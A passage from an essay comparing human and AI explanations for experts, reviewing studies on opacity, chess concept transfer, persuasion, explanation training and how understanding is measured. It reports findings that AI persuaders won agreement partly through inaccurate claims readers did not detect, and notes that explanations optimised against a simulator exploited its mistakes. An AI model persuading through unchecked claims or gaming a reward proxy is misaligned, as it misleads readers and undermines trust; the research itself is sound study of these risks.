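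The other situation involves what Günther and Kasirzadeh call proper black boxes, whose reasons nobody can put into words even when they are working well. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 numbers representing pixel colours. One of its decisive features might be x₁⁷ × 1/x₂³ × x₄ × ∛x₅, where each x is one of these numbers. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this feature. Perhaps the network would have answered "dog" if one pixel had been blue, but the same pixel may make no difference in the next picture. Dennett only allows us to ascribe beliefs to a system if they help us predict what it will do, so the intentional stance fails here, and so does the premise that algorithms can give the same kind of reasons as people. Nobody can check whether a simplified explanation in words is faithful to a feature that nobody understands.

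One reply is that people also rely on features they have no names for. When the physicians in the elbow X-ray study named the key finding at once, they may have been responding to patterns they could not have put into words, yet their colleagues accept a short reason. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, published in *Hastings Center Report*, defends simplified explanations along these lines. It argues that even approximations can improve users' working understanding of a system and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. If that is right, a true black box can still be useful to a doctor. Günther and Kasirzadeh's solution of explaining such systems by their design would probably help her less, since the formula for the dog feature already describes it completely and tells her nothing.

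### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that the comparison overlooks what people do after giving a reason. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant because she dislikes his manner, but says he lacks experience. If she then hires someone with no experience, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. Knowing this, she has a motive to apply the reason she gave, and it becomes a real factor in her later decisions. So even a false explanation of a past decision can make a person more predictable.

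Peters contrasts this with a variation on Rudin's rearrest example, in which the system relies on ethnicity and a separate program explaining its outputs cites age. The explanation has no effect on the system, so the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it. An official who had cited age would feel some pressure to go by age next time. Peters adds that people have learned to expect this kind of commitment from anyone who gives reasons, and may wrongly expect it from a machine that phrases its explanations the same way.

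There is some evidence that people keep to the reasons they give. In follow-ups to experiments that tricked people into defending a choice they hadn't made, participants tended to keep to the choice they had defended, in one case a week later. Peters also argues that the opacity of an expert's intuitions is less worrying than that of patterns a network found by itself, because her intuitions often began as rules that she learned consciously and that her profession had already examined. He grants that people absorb prejudices in the same way and don't always act on the reasons they give, and he says he knew of no study comparing how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

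This is a real difference between a colleague and most explanation software, but it helps an expert less than it might seem to. A radiologist who asks why a colleague called a nodule malignant has to decide about this patient, and the colleague's future consistency doesn't make his explanation of today's scan more accurate. Commitment can also entrench a mistake, as it did for the people who went on preferring an option they had never chosen. Peters takes it as a sign of reliability that people seldom accuse each other of inconsistency, but if Bonezzi and colleagues are right about projection, people may not notice the inconsistencies.

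The contrast is also less sharp for newer systems. Peters has in mind a decision model with a separate explainer attached. When a language model writes its reasons before its answer, the reasons can influence the answer, because the model generates it from text that includes them. That influence normally ends with the conversation, however.

### Familiar and unfamiliar opacity

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human deciders, and if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. Hill grants the first premise for the sake of argument and disputes the second. He argues that we tolerate human opacity because the hidden processes in people are stable, similar from one person to the next and fairly safe, whereas those in AI systems change quickly and vary with each system's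 data and goals. Two deciders could therefore be equally opaque while one was much more dangerous.

Hill's most dramatic example comes from writers who fear that a powerful AI might carry out its instructions in a disastrous way, such as by turning the universe into paper clips. No human official would do that, however little we know about her brain. His more ordinary example is discrimination. People have learned to look for the ways other people are prejudiced, but an algorithm's unfairness might take new forms and be hidden in new ways. The COVID-19 models that relied on letters printed on X-ray films show that machines can also make unfamiliar errors unrelated to prejudice. Radiologists make plenty of errors, but a colleague would hardly think to check whether they had based a diagnosis on the lettering.

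Zerilli and colleagues have a good answer to part of this, because they say that standards should depend on the stakes, and a tendency to fail in strange ways raises the stakes. Hill denies that he is defending a double standard, since he would demand the same of any new kind of human whose mind was as unfamiliar. He also overstates their conclusion, because they favour greater transparency and mainly dispute what form it should take. The remaining disagreement is about facts. The spaceship experiment gives Hill some support, since the students could predict a human player better than they could predict a network. But a hospital can keep one version of a model unchanged and test it on thousands of past cases, which makes its hidden processes more stable than a tired doctor's. Testing might also do more to expose an unfamiliar error than a short list of reasons, which would do little.

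### Judging both by their track record

If neither people nor machines can reliably show what drove a decision, perhaps we should judge both by how often they are right. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though why it works is still uncertain. London explains that to fully justify a recommendation, an expert has to ground it in a causal model and in the principles of her field. Requiring this every time would have ruled out some very useful drugs.

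A comment on the study by Bonezzi and colleagues in *The Psychologist*, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, similarly suggests that a record of good decisions would ease worries about an algorithm, just as it does about a person. It adds that someone has to show that the algorithm is more accurate in areas such as hiring, healthcare and punishment. This condition is fair, and an explanation can't substitute for it, because good reasons don't make a system safe if it is often wrong.

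But a track record is an average, and an expert has to decide about one case at a time. She needs appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no diagnostic question correctly in 950 of 1,000 cases. A doctor who always follows it makes 50 errors. If she overrules it 40 times and it was wrong in 25 of those cases, she corrects 25 errors, adds 15 of her own and ends up with 40. If it was wrong in only 10 of them, she corrects 10, adds 30 and ends up with 70. The system is 95 per cent accurate in both scenarios, and she can't work out from that figure which cases to overrule.

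The comparison with drugs supports her. Doctors didn't know how aspirin relieved pain, but they could still learn which patients shouldn't take it, such as those with bleeding ulcers. A hospital can do something similar for an AI system by reporting its accuracy separately for children, for smokers or for scans from older machines. This helps with common kinds of patient, but the more unusual the patient, the fewer comparable cases there are, and unusual patients are the ones an experienced doctor is most likely to worry about. A track record may be enough where nobody could overrule the system anyway, but those uses are also the ones that worry people most. In a 2025 review, Blackman found the arguments against letting unexplainable systems act alone in medicine compelling, but did not extend this verdict to all unexplainable medical AI. Mathematics is a partial exception, since a computer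 can check every step of a proof and leave no doubt that the theorem is true, though readers may still want to know why.

An explanation could help the doctor in a single case by showing that the system overlooked something she knows, such as that the patient has had part of a lung removed. A faithful account of the decision is useful for this, but so is a sound explanation of the subject, which she can compare with her patient. A post on a BMJ blog considers a second AI system that writes a medical justification for the first one's recommendation. Trained doctors can usually tell a good justification from a bad one, so a bad one would be a sign that the recommendation is wrong. The post also gives an objection, with lithium as the example. Medical knowledge has gaps, and the best treatment will sometimes have no plausible justification, so a doctor who ignored every recommendation without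 one would make worse decisions overall.

The objection shows that the doctor shouldn't reject a machine's conclusion solely because its justification is bad. She can still take a bad justification as a reason to repeat the scan or ask for a second opinion, as she would if a colleague with an excellent record gave her a muddled answer about a difficult patient.

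## The view that machines can explain to experts as well as people do, or better

Explaining is a skill, and some people are much better at it than others. On this view, engineers can train a machine in the same skill, and it will have some advantages over a busy colleague. It can reword an answer for a student or a specialist, take as many follow-up questions as the reader has, and draw on more literature than anyone could read. It may even have learned something that no expert knows. AI systems already write explanations for experts. Dr. CaBot sets out diagnostic reasoning for doctors, and other systems write mathematical proofs.

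Most of these advantages apply to explaining a subject. A machine could explain very well why a treatment works and still be no better than a person at reporting what led to its own recommendation.

### Explanations built around the reader

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose an approach they call Explanatory AI. If an AI system recommends changing a patient's medication dose, standard explanation software might list how much each factor affected the recommendation, such as +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function. These numbers help an engineer check the model, but a nurse is more likely to want to know why the change makes sense for this patient. Explanatory AI would answer that question in ordinary language, using medical knowledge as well as the model's output.

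Meske and colleagues interviewed six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. The nurses wanted explanations that sounded like advice from a colleague. They would accept more detail on a quiet evening shift but wanted only the main point when they were busy. One of the AI experts complained about having to search through 30 plots presented at once. The researchers then drew sample screens, including a wound-care assistant with one button for immediate help and another for the reasons behind a treatment. They haven't tested these designs on users, so the proposal gives a good idea of what readers want but no evidence that the designs would help them understand more.

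The proposal distinguishes plausibility from truth, agreement with professional knowledge, and fidelity to the model or source being explained. Under its rules, an explanation may leave things out but may never give a reason that the model or source doesn't support, and the software should normally withhold any statement it can't verify. These rules are sensible but hard to enforce, since researchers have only indirect tests of whether an explanation is faithful to a model. They matter because, in the interviews, some users felt more confident after a short, confident explanation even when they didn't fully understand the system.

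### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

The best evidence that a machine can teach experts something new comes from chess. AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that its neural network encodes many concepts that human players use, although it never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players don't have.

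AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses these estimates to explore how the game could continue. The researchers started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 rating points stronger, preferred different moves. Such positions are likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.

For each position, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with other lines that it had considered and rated as worse. Every step of a line produces a pattern of activity in the network, which is just a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a set of weights that gives the preferred line a weighted total at least as high as the worse lines at every step:

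minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activity at step t of the preferred line and of a worse line, and v is the list of weights. The term ‖v‖₁ adds up the sizes of the weights, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero. If AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, the inequality runs the other way. Each v is a candidate concept that might correspond to something like gaining space on the board, but the method doesn't name it.

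Many candidates applied to only one position or repeated something players already knew, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first checked whether another machine could learn each concept. They collected more positions where the same weights separated good lines from bad ones, and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in those positions. They trained this weaker player on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They counted a concept as teachable if the player improved faster than it did when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

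The other filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and extracted the main patterns from each set. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's patterns than from the human ones, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Passing this filter shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, though some player may already have thought of it.

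Four grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. A preprint of the same study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player got three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept and no description in words. They solved the puzzles, studied them with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

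| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop there in two moves, first attacking from another square so that Black would push a pawn and weaken the king's defences. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead, a sacrifice that loses without this weakness. The grandmaster, who called AlphaZero's move clever, went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

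The study was small and had no comparison group. No human teacher taught other grandmasters, so the study can't show that AlphaZero teaches better than a good coach. No one practised on ordinary puzzles of similar difficulty either, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from these particular concepts. The examples may just have encouraged the players to look for strange moves, though Schut and colleagues point out that players at this level do that anyway. Answers were also marked correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move.

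AlphaZero gave no reasons either. The researchers chose the examples, and they admit it isn't obvious what the puzzles for a concept have in common. A player could therefore learn to use an idea that nobody can state. This hardly matters in chess, since players can find out whether a move works by playing on, but a doctor couldn't test an equally strange idea so easily.

### Convincing readers without informing them

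Language models do give fluent reasons, but a reader may be convinced by them without learning anything true. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

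The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI also did better than professional canvassers, winners of a persuasion tournament and ordinary people. Many of the debaters later had about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, but their effect rose by only one point, which could be chance.

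The AI's lead seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent.

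Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. These results are a reason to be wary of judging explanations by asking readers whether they found them helpful.

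The experiments measured agreement, so the results are not evidence that the AI helped people understand the issues. A participant who changed her mind because of a false statistic counted as much as one who followed a sound argument, and the researchers did not test what participants knew afterwards. When they contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

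The participants weren't specialists, and an expert would probably catch more of the false claims in her own field. The AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0). But even a specialist would struggle to check 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes. A machine's ability to cite widely and answer everything can therefore make its explanations harder to check. A colleague who gives one or two reasons, as Miller says people usually do, leaves time to question them.

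### Training explanations on readers' decisions

Defenders of machine explanation can reply that what a model learns depends on what its training rewards. A model rewarded for winning readers' approval will learn to please them, but engineers can instead reward it for helping readers reach the right answer. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on the task of telling whether a person or an AI system had written a short post. The human posts came from Reddit and predated the release of ChatGPT. A language model wrote the others from summaries of the human posts.

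Each explanation was a list of two to six hints that began with "Look for" and included no verdict. The choice of hint can still influence the reader's judgment. For example, one AI-written post described its supposed author as pumped but also nervous about a new job. This seems human to a reader told to look for informal, emotional words, but artificial to one told to look for neatly balanced contrasts.

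The training had several steps:

1. Three language models each wrote an explanation for every post, and the researchers kept the two that differed most.
2. Volunteers read a post with one of these explanations and decided who had written it. The 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions and got 51.3 per cent right, hardly better than guessing.
3. The researchers used these decisions to train a simulator, a small network that predicts how likely readers are to answer "human" or "AI" after seeing a given post and explanation.
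4. Another language model, Qwen 3.6, wrote eight explanations for each of a new set of posts. The simulator estimated the probability p that a reader would answer correctly after seeing each one. The model's reward was log p, minus small penalties for length and for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

Because of the logarithm, the reward drops most steeply for the worst explanations. A fall in p from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the reward almost six times as much as a fall from 0.9 to 0.8.

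Shu and colleagues then assigned 1,277 participants at random to see different kinds of explanation, or none, with posts that the model hadn't trained on. These are the estimated shares of correct decisions:

| Explanations shown | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2% |
| From the untrained model | 51.2% |
| From the untrained model, after it saw examples of helpful and misleading explanations | 53.1% |
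| From a model trained on which explanations readers preferred | 54.0% |
| From a model trained to classify the posts correctly itself | 54.7% |
| From a model trained on the decisions of simulated readers | 55.2% |
| From a model trained on real readers' decisions | 63.8% |

The preference result is the most relevant to the objection about persuasion. People chose explanations trained on preferences over untrained ones 62 per cent of the time, but these explanations helped readers much less than the ones trained on decisions. The volunteers also tended to prefer an explanation when it was more than 50 words longer than the alternative, which fits the finding that quantity persuades. In a second test, readers judged whether a speech in the US Congress came from a Democrat or a Republican. They got 61.7 per cent right with explanations trained on decisions and 50.7 per cent right with none.

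So helping readers decide correctly can be separated from winning their approval. It is less clear whether the readers understood more, because they may simply have picked up on the verdict that the hints implied. For AI-written posts, 81 per cent of the explanations trained on decisions pointed to features that people associate with AI, compared with under 40 per cent for every other method. A reader who took the hint would do better without learning anything about how AI systems write. The participants as a group also showed no clear improvement as they judged more posts. One of the comparison models classified 85.6 per cent of the posts correctly by itself, so a reader who only wanted the right answer would have done better to ask for its verdict.

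The readers were unpaid volunteers from the general public, and specialists might ignore hints that contradicted their own knowledge. The method also needs many cases with known answers. A hospital could use biopsy results to train explanations of whether a nodule is malignant, but this would be harder for treatment decisions on which experts disagree. A model optimised against a simulator may also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. In this study, the simulator predicted that readers would get 71 per cent right with the explanations it had helped to train, but they got 64 per cent.

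The chess study tested learning better in one respect, because the grandmasters had to solve new puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, whereas Shu and colleagues left the hints on the screen. They could measure how much readers had learned by removing the hints and asking the readers to judge another set of posts.

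## How understanding is measured and why the measure can change the result

Readers in Shu and colleagues' experiment preferred one set of explanations but made better decisions with another, so which set was better depended on what the researchers measured. Studies of explanations use at least six measures: readers' ratings, how often readers accept the advice, whether they can predict the explainer's next answer, how often they get the task right, how many of the explainer's errors they catch, and how well they do later without help. Scores like T-FIX's are based on the text itself and involve no reader. The measures can give different results, partly because they test understanding of different things.

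In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2023) separate three things a reader might understand: what is true of the task, what the model will predict, and where the model errs. For the radiologist with the lung-nodule system, this means knowing which nodules are malignant, which ones the system will classify as malignant, and which ones it will misclassify. In the 2022 preprint, they identify 32 papers that measured people's understanding in experiments. Every behavioural measure they knew of concerned one of the three.

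Their main result is that a reader can learn only about the model from an explanation alone. She needs some knowledge of her own before the explanation can improve her understanding of the task or the model's errors. Suppose an explanation shows the radiologist that the system relies mostly on size. She can predict that it will give a large, smooth nodule a high score. To see that this score may be a mistake, she must also know that large nodules can be harmless. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes two kinds of knowledge that help with this: which features should matter and how they should matter. A lay reader may have neither, so an experiment on lay readers can miss a benefit that a specialist would get.

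### Ratings and confidence

The easiest measure is to ask readers whether an explanation was clear, satisfying or helpful. Ratings can reveal problems that only a reader would notice, such as tedious wording or unfamiliar terms. But they are bad at detecting placebic explanations, which sound like explanations but contain no new information.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested such explanations on 189 lay people in the United States. The task was to choose the best age for someone to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Claiming later brings larger payments but for fewer years. Participants practised on ten invented cases, saw the answer after each one, and then took a test of ten new cases without help. During practice, a third of them got no explanations. Another third got placebic ones, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person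 the most in the long run. The rest got useful ones, for example that this person had a long lifespan and should claim later to get larger payments.

| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.52 |

The useful explanations led to clearly smaller errors than the placebic ones, although their lead over no explanations could be due to chance on this measure. Yet the two groups that got explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent that supposedly wrote them, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. (The researchers had written both sets.)

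The result is less clear for the question closest to understanding, which asked participants how much the explanations had helped them understand the cases. They rated the useful explanations slightly higher, but the study was too small to show whether the difference was real. People who gave higher ratings on this question also tended to make smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.32. However, they had already seen their test results, so they may have been rating their own success. Shymanski and colleagues also point to some evidence that ratings are more informative when they come from specialists, like those who noticed the language model's factual mistakes in the study by Feustel and colleagues.

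Confidence is another kind of rating, and it can rise while accuracy falls. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked hard questions that the AI got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but they almost stopped doing so when AI advice was available. They were right about a third as often as people without AI and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones weakened the effect but didn't remove it. Since the advice was always wrong, the experiments couldn't test whether people can tell good advice from bad.

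### Agreement with the advice

Agreement is the share of cases in which readers accept the advice. Unlike a rating, it shows whether an explanation changes what people do. But it rises whether readers accept more right answers or more wrong ones.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) measured both evaluators' agreement with AI and the quality of their decisions. The 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a health challenge run by MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures. Depending on the condition, they worked alone, saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject an entry, or saw the recommendation with written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19 per cent more likely to decide as GPT-4 recommended. Adding written reasons made evaluators follow the recommendation more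 often but did not improve their decisions.

An earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), reports that the reasons made no clear difference on objective criteria. On criteria that called for personal judgement, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with reasons. This was true of both the 72 experts and the 156 other evaluators, although "expert" only meant that someone worked for, sponsored or reviewed for MIT Solve.

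Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version of the paper, which finds that the reasons led evaluators to reject more entries that an independent expert panel thought should advance. The versions differ on whether people given both the recommendation and the reasons did better than people working alone, but neither finds that the reasons improved decisions. No condition included reasons written by a person, so a colleague's reasons might have been just as misleading.

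Counting how often people override the advice has the same weakness. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an experiment in which participants overrode an AI system 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanations highlighted gender than when they highlighted task-relevant features. The extra overrides were no more accurate.

### Predicting the explainer's next answer

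Researchers can test whether readers understand a model by showing them some of its answers with explanations and then asking them to predict its answer to a new case. This measure can expose an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, since readers will make bad predictions even if they liked it. But a reader could predict every answer the model gives without knowing which ones are wrong.

Prediction is easy if the model nearly always gives the same answer, so the results need a baseline, such as the score from always guessing "success" in the spaceship experiment. The new case should also come without an explanation, because the explanation might give the answer away. The same test would work for a human explainer. A radiologist could read a colleague's explanations of 20 scans and then try to predict the colleague's verdicts on 20 more. This would provide the comparison of human and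 AI explanations that Peters could not find.

This measure is easily confused with a test of whether readers know where the model errs. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) describes one of its tests as predicting the model, but in that test readers saw forecasts of a household's electricity consumption and chose which of four ranges each forecast's error fell into. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this is a question about the model's errors. Readers chose correctly 42 per cent of the time with the model's data and 39 per cent when they also had a well-written explanation, a difference that could easily be chance. The readers were two language models standing in for people, so human readers might do better or worse.

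### Accuracy and caught errors

Most readers probably care about accuracy on the task in the end. But the AI's answer may account for most of any gain in accuracy, so researchers have to measure how well people do when they see the answer without an explanation. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, did this with 27 master's students and a set of visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. The students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, either a text or an attribution map. They were right 37.0 per cent of the time alone, 49.8 per cent after the answer and 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale, but rose to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

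Overall accuracy can also hide how readers deal with the AI's mistakes. In a second experiment, 100 students each attempted ten puzzles, either alone or with an AI that was right on six of them. Those who read a language model's explanations corrected 16.2 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, while those who instead saw an estimated probability for each option corrected 37.5 per cent. Yet their overall accuracy was similar, at about 57 and 60.5 per cent respectively, because the readers of the explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers.

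The gap in error recovery looks large but may be due to chance. Each group had only 20 people, and a test across all four kinds of AI support gave a p-value of 0.055, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different models. The paper was first titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), and a revision in August 2026 dropped both the title and the strong claim behind it.

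In a third experiment, 80 students answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They all saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six right and four wrong.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Correct overall | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | – |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 3.26 |
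| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.85 |
| Explanation written by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.40 |

Here the ratings and the results agreed, and the machine's explanations did better than the experts'. This may differ from the puzzle result because readers can check an argument about a passage by rereading the passage, but have to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. But the two experiments also used different models and explanations, so Cohen and colleagues can't tell which difference mattered. The expert explanations came from an earlier study and may have differed from ChatGPT-5's in length or style. The readers were students with backgrounds in science and engineering, and even the best group failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

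Error-catching is also an incomplete measure, because a reader who rejects every answer will never accept a wrong one. Appropriate reliance requires accepting right answers as well as rejecting wrong ones, so researchers also have to report the share of right answers that readers accept.

### Performance without help

The remaining measure is how well people do once the explanations are gone. It suits explanations of a subject best, because a reader who has learned why something is true should be able to apply that knowledge elsewhere. The pension study and the chess study with AlphaZero both used this measure.

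This measure can reveal harm that accuracy with help would miss. An explanation might correctly call a nodule benign but give a bad reason, such as its location in the left lung. The radiologist would get that case right but might get the next one wrong. Good advice can also leave people less able to perform without it. MIT News' *AI's impact on cognitive ability* summarises a study in which people who relied on AI to verify facts became 15 per cent worse at detecting fake news without it.

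A test taken without help is a weaker measure of whether someone understands a particular system. A radiologist could learn to read nodules very well from the system's explanations and still not know when the system fails. Researchers also need a comparison group that gets the same practice without explanations, because people improve with practice alone.

### The value of an explanation as a formula

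Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, cite an analysis that pooled many experiments on AI-assisted decisions and found no significant improvement from explanations. They think researchers should first calculate whether an explanation could have helped at all.

They start with the best average payoff that anyone could get from some information V:

R(V) = Eᵥ [ maxₐ Eₛ [ u(a, s) | v ] ]

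Here s is the true state, such as whether a patient has a disease, a is the action taken, and u(a, s) is the payoff. For each value v that the information can take, an ideal decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected payoff. R(V) is the average of these highest expected payoffs, weighted by how often each v occurs. R(∅) is the highest expected payoff for someone who knows only how common each state is.

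Let Z be the explanation, X all the information about the case, and H the decision the reader makes without the explanation, which stands in for what she already knows. These are the gains in the best attainable payoff:

| | From the explanation itself | From everything about the case |
|---|---|---|
| For someone who knows only how common each state is | R(Z) − R(∅) | R(X) − R(∅) |
| Beyond what the reader already knows | R(H, Z) − R(H) | R(X) − R(H) |

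Some invented numbers show how this works for a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. Following an example by Guo and colleagues, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing no biopsy scores 0.5. Suppose 40 per cent of patients have the disease. Without more information, it is best never to do a biopsy, so R(∅) is 0.5. Now suppose an explanation mentions spikes for half of the patients, and 70 per cent of those patients have the disease, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. It is then best to do a biopsy only when the explanation mentions spikes, and the average score is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the explanation is worth 0.1 by itself. But if the doctor was already doing biopsies on exactly those patients, R(H) and R(H, Z) are both 0.6, and the explanation adds no value to what she already knows.

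Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the case data and the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. A real radiologist can still gain from one, because it may help her notice or use something in the scan that she would have missed. The proof doesn't cover an explanation from a colleague who has examined the patient and knows something that isn't in the file. His explanation might help the radiologist more than a machine's simply because he had more information, so a comparison should give both explainers the same file.

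The framework also defines behavioural value as people's actual average payoff with the explanation minus their average payoff without it. Guo and colleagues calculated this for two older experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, which they were bad at without help. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. So at least part of the benefit may have come from something other than the information in the highlights, such as more trust in the AI.

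In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Explanations written by experts made essentially no difference to accuracy, and machine explanations changed it by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The explanations contained almost nothing useful that readers hadn't already got from the review, which the formula suggests is why accuracy barely changed. A tie on this kind of task is weak evidence that people and machines explain equally well.

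The formula works only when there is a right answer the reader doesn't yet know and researchers can assign a number to each outcome. A mathematician who reads a correct proof already knows the theorem is true, so to apply the formula, researchers would have to give her another task, such as deciding whether the same method proves a related theorem.

### An invented comparison of two explanations

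In an invented example, readers rate explanation A higher than explanation B. With A, they accept 95 per cent of the AI's right answers and 70 per cent of its wrong ones; with B, they accept 90 per cent and 30 per cent. When readers reject a wrong answer, they find the right one 60 per cent of the time. When they reject a right answer, they still end up with it 20 per cent of the time, perhaps after checking again.

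Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. A's readers accept 76 of the right answers and reject 4, but on average they still get 0.8 of those 4 cases right. They also reject 6 of the 20 wrong answers and correct 3.6 of those, for a total of 80.4 correct cases. B's readers accept 72 right answers and get 1.6 of the other 8 cases right. They reject 14 wrong answers and correct 8.4 of those, for a total of 82.0.

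| Measure | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' rating | Higher | Lower |
| AI answers accepted, if the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases | 90 | 78 |
| Wrong AI answers corrected | 18% | 42% |
| Correct answers, if the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases | 80.4 | 82.0 |
| Correct answers, if the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases | 92.1 | 89.5 |

A does better on ratings and agreement, B does better on catching errors, and which does better on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. They are equally accurate when the AI is right in about 86 per cent of cases. Above that, B's readers lose more by doubting right answers than they gain by catching wrong ones. A reader who always accepted the better AI's answer would get 95 cases right, more than either group. Counting correct answers also treats all errors as equally bad. If missing a tumour is much worse than ordering an unnecessary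 biopsy, B could still be the better choice even with the better AI.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found a similar trade-off among 257 medical students who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which it was in 73 per cent of cases, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. This works out to an average gain of about 3.3 points. If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would lower accuracy overall with an AI that was right less than about 44 per cent of the time. Reporting only the average would have hidden the harm, which was worst for competent students who were appropriately unsure of themselves and whose accuracy fell by 12.4 points when the AI was wrong.

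### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

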